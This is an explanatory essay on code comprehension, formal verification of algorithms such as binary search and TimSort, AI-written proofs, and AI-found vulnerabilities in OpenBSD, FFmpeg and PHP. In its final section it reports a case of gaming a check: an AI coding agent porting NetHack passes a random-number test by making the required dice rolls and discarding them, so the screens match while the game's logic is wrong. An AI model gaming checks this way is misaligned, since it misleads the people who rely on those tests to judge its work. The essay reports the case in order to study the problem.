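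The patterns are also common outside the contest, which encourages bad code. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) counted the 15 patterns in 14 major C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel, and found one every 23 lines on average. *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021), an experiment with 132 students, found that such patterns also cause mistakes in Java, making them between 2.7 and 56 times as likely.

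A right answer doesn't prove that the reader understood the code. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (2020), Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues listened to five students and nine professional programmers explain their reasoning about eight snippets each. Some gave the correct output for the wrong reasons. Others understood the confusing pattern but made a mistake in an unrelated part of the snippet. The earlier experiments counted only right and wrong answers, so this makes their results harder to interpret.

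### Checking a specification

When code is hard to read, people can read its specification instead and leave the code to a proof tool. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined how well people read such specifications. Researchers often call specifications in formal logic "interpretable", but of 25 papers that made such claims, Siu and colleagues found none that had tested the claims on people other than the papers' own authors.

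Their own experiment had 62 participants and used a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into any of the red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification that blue's plan had to satisfy. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that hold over time. For example, `G[470,491](z < 1.69)` means that *z* stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

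On average, participants got 45 percent right. Half of the specifications in the experiment were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. That would be the same mistake as tracing a program on one input and concluding that it works on every input.

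Replacing the symbols with English sentences, or arranging the conditions as a decision tree, made no significant difference to the score, so the notation was not the only difficulty. Many people still preferred the English. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were very confident in their answers, equally so whether they were right or wrong.

### Noticing a transparent model's mistakes

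People who want transparent AI often hope that users can then see when a model goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this hope in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used two or eight features, but its predictions for nearly all the apartments were the same in every version, so any difference between groups came from how the experimenters presented the model.

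The clear model with two features added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw it were the best at predicting its output, so it was highly simulatable in Lipton's terms. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box.

The experimenters also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

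The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people made their own estimates for all the apartments before seeing the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had been distracting people from the odd combination of rooms, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message pointing it out. Among participants who didn't see the message, those with the clear model again did worse than those with the black box, but there was no significant difference among those who saw it.

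The harm from transparency was therefore easy to remove. But even then, seeing the weights gave people no advantage in correcting the model.

### Experts, time and tools

Participants in these experiments were mostly students, online workers or other volunteers with no special training, and they had limited time. The people who check critical software or a powerful AI system would presumably do better, but it is hard to say how much better.

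Experience helped somewhat in Basili and Selby's study. The eight most senior professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, found 5.0 faults per program, compared with 3.9 for the junior ones, but they still missed about four in every nine. The professionals spent a little under three hours on each program, and more time might have helped. But they knew there were faults to find, whereas most people who read a textbook or a standard library assume the code works.

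The pricing experiments are weaker evidence about experts. They involved one kind of model and one kind of decision, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that specialists might behave differently. The researchers themselves, for example, saw from the model's weights that it would overvalue bathrooms, and used this to design the apartment with three bathrooms. Transparency can evidently help someone who is looking for a model's weaknesses rather than pricing an apartment.

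Tools matter at least as much as expertise. Peters, Bloch and many other excellent programmers read TimSort without seeing that its invariant could fail. De Gouw's team found the problem after months of work with KeY, which identified the statement it could not prove. Participants in the experiments had no such tool, so the results show what people can do by reading, running tests or working things out by hand.

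The experiments also did not include AI-written code. People may read such code with different expectations, and its mistakes may differ from the kinds human programmers usually make.

More readers would also help if they missed different things. Across all participants, code readers found 54 percent of the faults. If each reader had an independent 54 percent chance of finding any given fault, three readers would find about 90 percent between them. But some faults are much harder to notice than others. One program printed the error message "word to long", and only about a tenth of the people who worked on it reported the misspelling, though some may have thought it too trivial to mention. At that rate, three readers would have about a 27 percent chance of catching it. The overflow in binary search was harder still to notice, because nearly every reader made the same assumption about adding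 two numbers.

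## What formal proof adds and what it leaves out

Formal verification doesn't depend on anyone spotting the mistake by eye. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists and philosophers argued fiercely about whether it could work for real software. Binary search and TimSort give some support to both sides.

### The dispute over program proof

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They started from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. After someone writes down a proof, colleagues listen to it, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it, generalize it and use it in their own work. This process exposes mistakes, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years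 later.

They argued that nothing like this would happen to the proof of a program, because such proofs are long, shallow and dull, and nobody would read them. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines and the word "VERIFIED", which he can only take on faith. They also doubted that the method would work for large systems. Real specifications are long and keep changing (the payroll of the French railways involved more than 3,000 pay rates), and changing one line can wreck a program. They saw no reason why many small proofs would add up to a big one.

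The journal printed eleven letters in reply, *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), and most were admiring, but Leslie Lamport's was not. He compared a program that has passed a few tests with a theorem checked by drawing a few diagrams. He also noted that the journal's policy for publishing programs, printed in the same issue as the article, had rules about indentation and comments but didn't require any demonstration that a program was correct.

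W. D. Maurer answered the article point by point. He wrote that small proofs can be combined into larger ones, because a proof about a program can rely on the specifications of the parts it calls, once someone has proved those parts correct. KeY, the tool that exposed the TimSort bug, works this way. To the objection that a programmer may not know the limits of his verified program, Maurer replied that the precondition states them. He conceded that a proof that ignores the machine's word size "is not complete" and needs a second proof about the program as it runs on the actual machine. This matters for binary search, because Jon Bentley published his proof of that algorithm four years later without the second part.

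De Millo and colleagues replied that Lamport and Maurer were confusing algorithms with programs, and that nobody had objective evidence that proofs worked even as well as casual testing. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport complained that their article had compared a sensible engineering approach without verification with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held, though he admitted there had been quite a few of them.

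The philosopher James Fetzer reopened the dispute nine years later in *Program Verification* (1988). He accepted that people can prove things about algorithms but denied that they can prove things about programs, because a program runs on a physical machine and no deduction can guarantee what a physical machine will do. If he was right, Tony Hoare was wrong to claim that a program's properties follow from its text.

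Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, gave what seems the best answer. In all applied mathematics, people prove theorems about a model and must learn from experience how well it fits the world. Proofs about programs are no worse off than proofs about anything else physical, and probably better off than most, since people understand the computers they have built. But Barwise also thought verification researchers sometimes forgot the difference between the model and the machine. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verified software needs no testing.

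Some of the 1979 predictions were wrong. De Millo and colleagues thought it impossible to verify any system large enough to do a real job, but Paulson describes seL4, the core of an operating system, as verified in all its functions. Nobody is going to read the proof about TimSort, which has nearly three million steps, but the attempt to construct it exposed the bug.

They were right about how mathematicians correct mistakes, though. It was other researchers, working without a proof tool, who found the error in the published argument for giving Java's stack 49 places. The article still divides people. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, reports that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose it for a collection of classic papers, a colleague wanted it left out. (This is Richard Lipton, one of its three authors, and not the Lipton who wrote about interpretable models.)

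### Three models of the integers

The midpoint line of binary search clearly shows Barwise's gap between model and machine. KeY offers three models of Java's integers, and *Theories*, a chapter of the book on the tool, introduces them using Joshua Bloch's bug as an example. A model is *sound* if everything proved with it is true of real Java programs, and *complete* if everything true of those programs can, in principle, be proved with it.

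| Model | A sum too large for an `int` | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical integers | Keeps its true value | No | No |
| Overflow prohibited | Becomes some unknown number | Yes | Only for programs that don't rely on overflow |
| Java integers | Wraps round | Yes | Yes |

Take the old line, `mid = (low + high) / 2`. The proof needs to show that `mid` lies between `low` and `high` whenever `low` is no greater than `high`. With mathematical integers, this takes one step:

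2 × `low` ≤ `low` + `high` ≤ 2 × `high`.

Halving each part of 2 × `low` ≤ `low` + `high` ≤ 2 × `high` gives `low` ≤ `mid` ≤ `high`, even after rounding down. The rest of Bentley's argument follows, and the tool reports that the faulty program is correct. The proof is valid, but it assumes that `low` + `high` can be arbitrarily large, which isn't true of the fixed-size integers the program uses on a real machine.

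With Java integers, the same step fails because the sum can wrap around to a negative number. Some tools can also find values that make it fail. The documentation for SBV, a Haskell library, shows it finding a `low` of 1,073,741,832 and a `high` of 1,107,296,257, which give a midpoint of −1,056,964,604.

The old line also fails when overflow is prohibited. That model treats a sum that is too large as an unknown number, so the midpoint is unknown too. Bloch's first repair, `low + (high - low) / 2`, passes in all three models because nothing in it overflows. His second repair, `(low + high) >>> 1`, is correct in Java but needs the Java model, because it relies on exactly how the sum wraps when it overflows. The prohibiting model does not specify this. People still use the prohibiting model because it keeps proofs simpler. The Java model brings remainder arithmetic into almost every calculation,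 even where no overflow can happen.

A user met this problem in 2010 and reported to the developers of Frama-C, a set of tools for checking C programs, that the old midpoint line passed verification in their binary search example (boris (2010), in *Addition that may overflow passes verification*). The developers closed the report with "no change required". Claude Marché, the developer assigned to it, also wrote *Binary Search, Java version*. A line near its top turns on overflow checking, and a comment beside the faulty midpoint gives the repair.

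Gobra, a verifier for the language Go, checks for overflow only if the user asks it to. Gobra's *Overflow Checking* page, which calls the feature experimental, shows that, with the check on, the tool rejects the old line and accepts the repaired one. Go's integers have 32 or 64 bits depending on the system, and Gobra assumes 64, so a list slightly too long for 32-bit positions passes unless the user adds a second option for 32-bit machines. "Verified" can therefore mean very different things for the same few lines, depending on settings that the code doesn't show.

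De Gouw and colleagues decided against using mathematical integers for TimSort because the proof would have little practical relevance. They used the Java model for functions that rely on overflow or manipulate bits, and prohibited overflow in the rest. They found another overflow in the function that extends short runs. If the stretch to sort starts and ends at position 2,147,483,647, the function adds 1, gets a negative position and tries to read an item there. TimSort never calls the function with those values, so users could not hit the problem. The team excluded the case by strengthening the function's precondition.

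### What the sorting proofs covered

In KeY's notation, a postcondition follows the word `ensures`. The postcondition that de Gouw and colleagues proved for TimSort as a whole reads, in full:

`ensures true;`

This condition holds whatever result the program produces. The actual requirement is in another line of the specification, `normal_behavior`, which requires the program to finish without an unexpected exception (Java's term for the kind of error that had crashed TimSort). A function that returned immediately without changing the list would satisfy this specification.

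Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, uses the same fact against Fetzer. Any program meets a specification that is always true, so verifying programs can't be impossible. The refutation is neat, but it also shows how little "verified" conveys without the specification.

To prove that TimSort never runs out of room on its stack, the team had to specify what nearly every function does to the runs. They wrote 508 lines of specification for 505 lines of code and applied almost 29,000 of the proof steps by hand, although most of those only removed irrelevant formulas. In 2015, the proof tool KeY could not handle two functions that merge runs, because there were too many possible paths through them. The team had to extend the tool before these functions could be proved. One group then specified and proved one of them in about two and a half working days. Another group, using a different strategy, needed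 about 30 working days for the other, which is its mirror image.

The proof doesn't show that the output is in order, that it contains the same items as the input, or that equal items keep their original order. It also assumes that the caller's rule for comparing items is consistent, because the team removed a branch that reports an error when the rule contradicts itself. None of this casts doubt on the repair of the crash.

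*A Verified Timsort C Implementation in Isabelle/HOL* (Zhang, Zhao and Sanan, 2018) proves less than its title suggests. The researchers described TimSort in Simpl, a small programming language inside the proof assistant Isabelle, and proved that the repaired merging rule keeps the invariant true for the whole stack. Their version treats run lengths as natural numbers with no upper limit. To simplify the proof, they fixed the minimum run length at 16 and assumed that the operation for copying part of a list works correctly.

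They then wrote the C program by hand, following the Simpl version. The proof does not connect the two, and they acknowledge that copying by hand can introduce mistakes. To check the C program, they sorted random lists with it and checked the results against C's standard sorting function. Their evidence that the output is sorted comes from these tests, and they left the full proof for later.

A different proof does cover the result. Java sorts plain numbers with a version of quicksort that splits a list into three parts around two chosen values, then sorts each part the same way. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues used KeY to prove that the output is in order, that it holds the same items as the input, and that no integer overflows. The second property matters because a program that replaced every number with 0 would also produce a list in order.

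The three proofs compare as follows:

| Proof | Output in order? | Same items? | Integers | What the proof is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Gouw and colleagues, TimSort | No | No | Overflow prohibited or Java, depending on the function | Repaired Java library code, with small changes |
| Zhang and colleagues, TimSort | No | No | No upper limit | A version in Simpl, later copied into C by hand |
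| Beckert and colleagues, quicksort | Yes | Yes | Proved free of overflow | Java library code, split into smaller functions |

Beckert and colleagues had to break one large function into smaller ones to make the proof manageable. The Java class they studied has more than 3,000 lines and four sorting methods. Their proof covers the quicksort, which handles large lists that aren't already partly in order. Michael Kirsten separately verified the method for short lists.

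The quicksort proof also showed that a loop invariant written in the source code was false, although the program was correct and nothing in it depended on the invariant. The false comment in TimSort mattered because the size of the stack depended on it. Both comments looked equally reliable to a reader, so only a proof could have shown with any certainty which one was harmless.

*The Java Verification Tool KeY* (Beckert, Bubel and colleagues, 2025) mentions a proof of a Java version of one of the fastest general-purpose sorting algorithms known.

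### An overflow in Java's linked list

Stijn de Gouw and Frank de Boer, two members of the TimSort team, later helped to verify another part of Java's library, as described in *Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY* (Hiep and colleagues, 2020). A linked list stores its items as a chain, in which each item records where its neighbours are. Java limits the length of an array, but a chain can grow for as long as there is memory.

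The class stores its item count in an `int` called `size`. When a program adds item number 2,147,483,648, the count wraps round to −2,147,483,648. Every item is still in the chain, but the functions that rely on the count stop working. A request for the first item fails because the class first checks that position 0 is less than `size`. Copying the items into an array also fails, since Java can't create an array of negative length. At 4,294,967,296 items, the count would be back at 0 and the list would appear empty.

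This is a bug because Java's documentation requires a collection with more than 2,147,483,647 items to give its size as 2,147,483,647. Hiep and colleagues verified a corrected version that refuses new items once it reaches the limit. If the proof had used mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, the count would have kept growing and the proof would not have revealed the overflow.

Like the binary search bug, this one appears only with an enormous amount of data. The code that causes it is even simpler, since it just adds 1 to a counter.

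### Testing verified software

Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, one of the people behind seL4, what was left to test in a fully verified system. Klein's list includes code that the proof assumes is correct, versions of the system that the proof doesn't cover, and speed. His team also tests the verified code itself, to confirm that the specification describes what they wanted.

The best-known test of verified software involved *compilers*, which translate source code into processor instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues generated random C programs and compared the results from different compilers. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every ordinary compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

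One of the compilers was CompCert, whose main translation stages Xavier Leroy and others had verified. Yang and colleagues found wrong translations in early versions of CompCert too, but these came from the unverified stage that first reads the C program. Another fault was in the description of the PowerPC processor that the proof relied on. The description omitted an instruction's 16-bit limit on a number, so CompCert produced numbers that didn't fit. After the developers fixed these problems, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrong code. The researchers found errors in the middle stages of all the other compilers, but none in CompCert's verified stages.

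In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it. Some could crash a server or give users wrong results. None was in the verified protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate.

All these bugs lay outside what the proofs had established. The *trusted base* of a proof is everything it assumes without checking, such as the compiler, the hardware and the proof checker. The trusted base also includes the code around a verified part, but that code is worth counting separately because someone could, in principle, verify it.

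| Place | Yang and colleagues, CompCert | Fonseca and colleagues, 16 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | None reported | 3 |
| Tools and machine descriptions in the trusted base | The missing 16-bit limit | 2, in the verification tools |
| Unverified code around the verified part | Errors in the first stage | 11, mostly where verified code meets the network and the disk |

Eleven of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems were in ordinary code that connects verified parts to the outside world. A proof can rule out such bugs only if it covers both sides of the connection.

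Verified code with no reported bugs may still contain some, because testers look where they expect to find them. But six years of processor time is a serious attempt to find bugs. The result favours verification, and it is the kind of objective evidence that De Millo and colleagues asked for in 1979.

### Proofs written by AI

Verification has always taken a lot of time or money. In 1979 Maurer offered to prove a two-page program for printing cheques correct for about $10,000, and agreed that this wasn't worth the money. De Gouw's team spent months on TimSort. Language models could change this, because a checker can test a proof however it was produced, so it doesn't matter if a model makes a hundred bad attempts before one passes.

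For *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write code and prove that it met the specification. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a tool for the Rust language), and 27 percent in Lean. The tasks differed, so the percentages don't rank the three fairly. Dafny and Verus also leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually requires more of it to be written out. On an older set of Dafny problems, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

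In those tasks, the models were given the specification. *Verina* (2025), by Ye and colleagues, also tested whether models could write the specification themselves, using 189 programming problems in Lean. The best model wrote correct code for well over half of the problems but an adequate specification for only about half, and it completed fewer than one in twenty proofs on the first attempt. Newer models are much better at proofs, but the checker still can't detect a wrong specification because it has nothing to compare the specification with.

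Marché's version of binary search shows how easily a specification can become too weak. It returns a position, or −1 if the key is absent, and its postcondition has two main parts:

- If the result is a position, the item there equals the key.
- If the result is −1 and the list was sorted, no item equals the key.

Without the second part, a program that always returned −1 would pass, and without the first, one that always returned 0 would pass on any non-empty list. Both parts are true of a correct binary search, so someone checking them one at a time would not notice if either were missing.

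A precondition can be faulty too. If it requires something impossible, such as a list of two items in which each is larger than the other, every program meets the specification because no input satisfies the precondition. A proof may also contain statements that the checker accepts without proof, using `sorry` in Lean or `assume` in Dafny. Both are useful while a proof is unfinished, but anyone who receives a proof from an AI has to make sure that none are left, which takes a simple text search. Judging the specification is harder, as Siu and colleagues' experiment showed.

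Even with a good specification and a complete proof, we still have to rely on the trusted base, the software that the proof assumes works correctly. In early 2026 AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how Kiran Gopinathan then tested it with the help of another AI agent. More than 100 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they exposed a fault in the part that reads zip archives, which had no proof, and a more serious one in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

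The runtime fault was an integer overflow. To reserve memory for a block of data, the runtime added the size of a short header to the size of the block. If a damaged or malicious file specified an enormous block size, the sum wrapped round to a small number. The runtime then reserved too little memory, and the program could write past the end of it.

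## AI that finds old bugs and AI-written code too large to read, 2025 and 2026

Kiran Gopinathan found the overflow in Lean's runtime with an AI agent's help. In 2026, AI models also found bugs in programs that people had used and reviewed for decades. In April, the AI company Anthropic announced that its new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, had taken a few weeks to find thousands of previously unknown *vulnerabilities*, bugs that an attacker could exploit.

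In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the search. They gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated machine, with a short request to find a vulnerability. The model usually read the code for possible bugs, then ran the program to check them. For a large project, it first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then took different files, starting with the highest-rated, and a final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and important. Human experts checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's developers.

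### Limits that real data never reached

One of the bugs was 27 years old. It was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in code that exchanges data with other computers. The data carry 32-bit sequence numbers, which start again from 0 after the largest one, so the larger of two numbers isn't always the later one. To put two numbers in order, OpenBSD subtracted one from the other and checked whether the result was negative, much like the comparison `a[i] - m > 0` in the faulty loop for finding the largest item. This gives the right order if the two numbers are less than 2³¹ apart, as genuine sequence numbers always are.

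When numbers are further apart, the answers can contradict each other. Suppose there were only 16 sequence numbers, from 0 to 15, and differences wrapped round to stay between −8 and 7:

| Comparison | True difference | After wrapping | Apparent order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 comes after 3 |
| 12 with 3 | 9 | −7 | 12 comes before 3 |
| 12 with 5 | 7 | 7 | 12 comes after 5 |

So 12 comes before 3 and after 5, although 5 comes after 3. One step in OpenBSD was safe only if no number could come both before an earlier number and after a later one. OpenBSD also failed to check one of the numbers it received from the other computer, so that computer could send a false one. This omission was usually harmless by itself, but together the two mistakes could crash the machine.

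A reviewer who read the two pieces of code separately could reasonably have approved both. The comparison is correct only if the numbers are less than 2³¹ apart, and a different part of the program had to guarantee that.

Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in all, and it reported several dozen other problems. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

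Another bug, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, which nearly every major service that uses video relies on to handle it. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. Each entry in the table can hold a number from 0 to 65,535, and 65,535 marks a block that doesn't yet belong to any slice. But the program can count far more slices than that. If a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last one has the same number as "no slice", and the program can't tell the two apart.

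Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so the clash never arises by accident, just as nobody in the 1980s searched a list of a billion items. The choice of 65,535 as a marker dates from 2003 and became dangerous in 2010, when a programmer reorganized the code around it. FFmpeg is among the most heavily tested programs in the world, and researchers have written papers about *fuzzing* such software, which means feeding it millions of random files and watching for crashes. Carlini and colleagues report that every fuzzer and human reviewer since 2010 had missed the bug. They think an attacker would find it hard to use the bug for anything worse than a crash.

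Both bugs make a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues focused on such errors partly because they are easy to confirm. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects them as the program runs, so the model can reliably check whether a suspected bug is real. Many other bugs give no such signal. When TimSort's invariant failed, for example, the list usually still came out correctly sorted.

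### A known problem in PHP

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, fixed two critical vulnerabilities. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the first could occur when PHP stopped a request for using too much memory. If this happened at the wrong moment, PHP left some of its internal data half-built and later treated it as complete. The second could occur after other fatal errors, when PHP might keep a record of where it had stored something for one request and use that record during the next, although the memory was no longer reserved for that item.

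Both depended on the assumption that an interrupted operation leaves nothing behind that could make a later one go wrong. But an invariant is often briefly false in the middle of an operation, as it was in the loop for finding the largest item. Normally the next instruction makes it true again, but if an error stops the program first, that instruction never runs. A reader looking for this kind of bug has to consider an interruption at every point where the program allocates memory, which PHP does constantly.

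People had noticed parts of the problem long before 2026. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, by Calif, the security company that reported the problem that year, traces its history. The researcher Stefan Esser had found a related vulnerability involving PHP's memory limit in 2004. A bug report in 2020 described how long variables could exhaust the memory and stop PHP from cleaning up its temporary files, but it seemed harmless and attracted little attention. In 2024 the security company Quarkslab carried out the first outside audit of PHP in years. Calif writes that the audit rediscovered the problem, but according to the PHP Foundation, one of PHP's own developers saw the first signs of it while fixing another issue that Quarkslab had reported.

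In either version, nobody could show in 2024 that an attacker could use the bug. PHP's security team found several possible fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, named after the company's program for securing widely used software, says that Calif had used the model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause on the same day, and Wiz, another security company, found both vulnerabilities independently. The PHP Foundation then made the repair its top security priority.

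The flaw is at least six years old, judging by the 2020 report, but its full age is unclear. A leaked list of affected versions went back to PHP 5.4, a much older release. The list is poor evidence, because Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, wrote that the leaks got most of the practical details wrong, though they were accurate about how serious the problem was.

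AI played a different role here than it did for OpenBSD, because people already knew that something was wrong in PHP and AI helped to show that it mattered. Java's maintainers had also left a known problem in place in 2015. When de Gouw's team explained TimSort's false invariant to them, they only made the stack bigger. PHP's October repair was also incomplete. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported on 19 November that PHP's developers had fixed seven more critical vulnerabilities, one of which came from that repair.

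### How much better AI has become at finding bugs

These cases show that AI can find bugs that years of review missed, but not how much Mythos Preview improved on earlier models. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separated finding a vulnerability from working out how to use it in an attack. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at using vulnerabilities in attacks, but found the practical gain in finding them unclear.

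The rise in recorded vulnerabilities in spring 2026 suggests that AI had become better at finding them, but increased spending may explain part of it. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organizations. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced the model, and 262 percent above it in May. Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use of its models for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs if someone had spent as much on running them. The security company AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had publicized. Recognizing a bug is presumably easier than finding it in a whole operating system, so AISLE's claim only partly supports doubts about the new model's advantage.

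The best test of the sceptical view was curl, a library for transferring data that people and AI tools had already checked thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and reported four others that weren't real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier tools at finding problems, though he and others noted that it raised relatively few false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview, and that its main advantage might be saving people time checking reports.

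The curl search may have found little because the searcher was weak or because there was little left to find. PHP is a reason not to assume the second. Calif expected to find nothing critical in PHP because others had already run extensive AI audits of the same code, and the PHP Foundation had arranged a scan with Claude Mythos earlier in the year. But Calif found the vulnerability within days, after asking questions prompted by Esser's work from 2004. A clean AI audit therefore doesn't establish that a program is free of serious bugs, and a person who knows the program's history can still make a large difference to what a model finds.

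False alarms also take up people's time. Between July and mid-October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that tests of unreleased models had led each company independently to mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. They told the US government before the public. They have not said which algorithms are affected or how they found the weaknesses. According to the companies, there is no immediate danger to the public, and the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.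 The Record (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid.

These weaknesses are in the published mathematics, so careful programming would not have prevented them. A program can be formally proved to follow an encryption algorithm's specification exactly and still fail to keep a secret, if the calculation is easier to undo than its designers believed. That belief usually rests on years of failed attempts by specialists to break the algorithm, because most cryptography in use has no proof that it is hard to break.

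Until the methods are public, outsiders can't tell whether the models noticed a mistake that generations of readers had overlooked, as happened with TimSort, or developed mathematics that no reader could have been expected to know. They also can't tell how much of the work people did. The announcement is good evidence that AI can find weaknesses in heavily studied mathematics, but it reveals almost nothing about why people had missed these.

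### Two versions of one fight

AI also writes code, often much faster than people can read it. In the summer of 2026, the well-known programmers Andrew Kelley and Jarred Sumner argued over whether tests are enough to catch the bugs in a million lines of code that nobody has reviewed. David Bau, who researches the internal workings of neural networks, took up the question with a smaller example in *Hunting Zombies* (2026).

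The example is NetHack, a dungeon exploration game that draws its world with letters and punctuation marks. Its latest version has 442,901 lines of code, written mostly by volunteers over more than four decades. In a public contest, AI coding agents try to *port* the game to JavaScript, which means rewriting it in that language. The organizers have 88 recorded games, each with a fixed sequence of keystrokes. After every keystroke, the port should draw the same screen as the original, about 22,000 screens in all. Contestants can see only half of the recorded games. The contest also checks whether each port generates the same random numbers as the original.

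In one of the public games, a knight's pony bites a kobold zombie. On the next screen the zombie is gone, a message announces its destruction, and the pony has moved into its place. Bau compared how two contestants produce these screens. One is Xeophon, an agent run by Florian Brand, and the other is Lockwo, built by Owen Lockwood. In outline, Xeophon's code for the fatal bite works like this:

```
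if the attacker is a saddled pony:
    roll for damage, and ignore the result
    print "The kobold zombie is destroyed!"
    roll again, and ignore the result
    remove the zombie
```

Lockwo's code follows the rules of the game:

```
roll for damage
subtract the damage from the defender's hit points
if the defender has less than 1 hit point left:
    print the message
    remove the defender
    roll to see how much the attacker grows
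```

A creature's hit points measure how much more damage it can take. Both programs draw identical screens, but the hidden numbers afterwards are different:

| | Original game | Lockwo | Xeophon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony's hit points | 7 out of 8 | 7 out of 8 | 7 out of 7 |
| Zombie's hit points when it disappears | 0 out of 2 | 0 out of 2 | 2 out of 2 |

In the original, the bite takes both of the zombie's hit points, and winning the fight raises the pony's maximum from 7 to 8. In Xeophon's version, the zombie disappears without losing any hit points, and the pony gains nothing. The code doesn't check the zombie's hit points, so a much tougher opponent could disappear the same way. The screen doesn't show the pony's missing point either, but that point could decide a later fight.

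Xeophon's useless dice rolls are there because the contest tracks random numbers. The organizers intended this check to test more than the game's visible behavior. Xeophon passed it by making the right rolls and discarding the results, because the check didn't cover whether a roll had any effect.

### Half a year of reading

Anyone who reads Xeophon's code for the bite can see the bug, because no combat rule should apply only to saddled ponies. But the bug is hard to come across because Xeophon wrote about 130,000 lines of JavaScript in five weeks, not counting code it later replaced. It added about 3,500 lines on an active day.

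In Basili and Selby's experiment, people spent nearly three hours on programs of at most 365 lines, or about 125 lines an hour at best. At that rate, one person would need 1,040 hours, or 26 weeks full-time, to read Xeophon's port. Reading each active day's output would take 28 hours. Some code is quicker to read, but even at five times the speed, reading the port would take more than a month.

By the definition used so far, Xeophon's port has code-level transparency, because it is written in one of the world's best-known languages and anyone can read every instruction. Bau argues that it is nevertheless opaque for the same reason as a large neural network, because there is too much of it. But a person who opens the port at the right page can understand the pony's fight in a few minutes, while a page of a neural network's weights would mean nothing to them. Finding the right page is still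 a serious problem. The original NetHack is even longer, but the people who wrote it presumably understood each part at the time, whereas possibly no one has ever read most of Xeophon's version.

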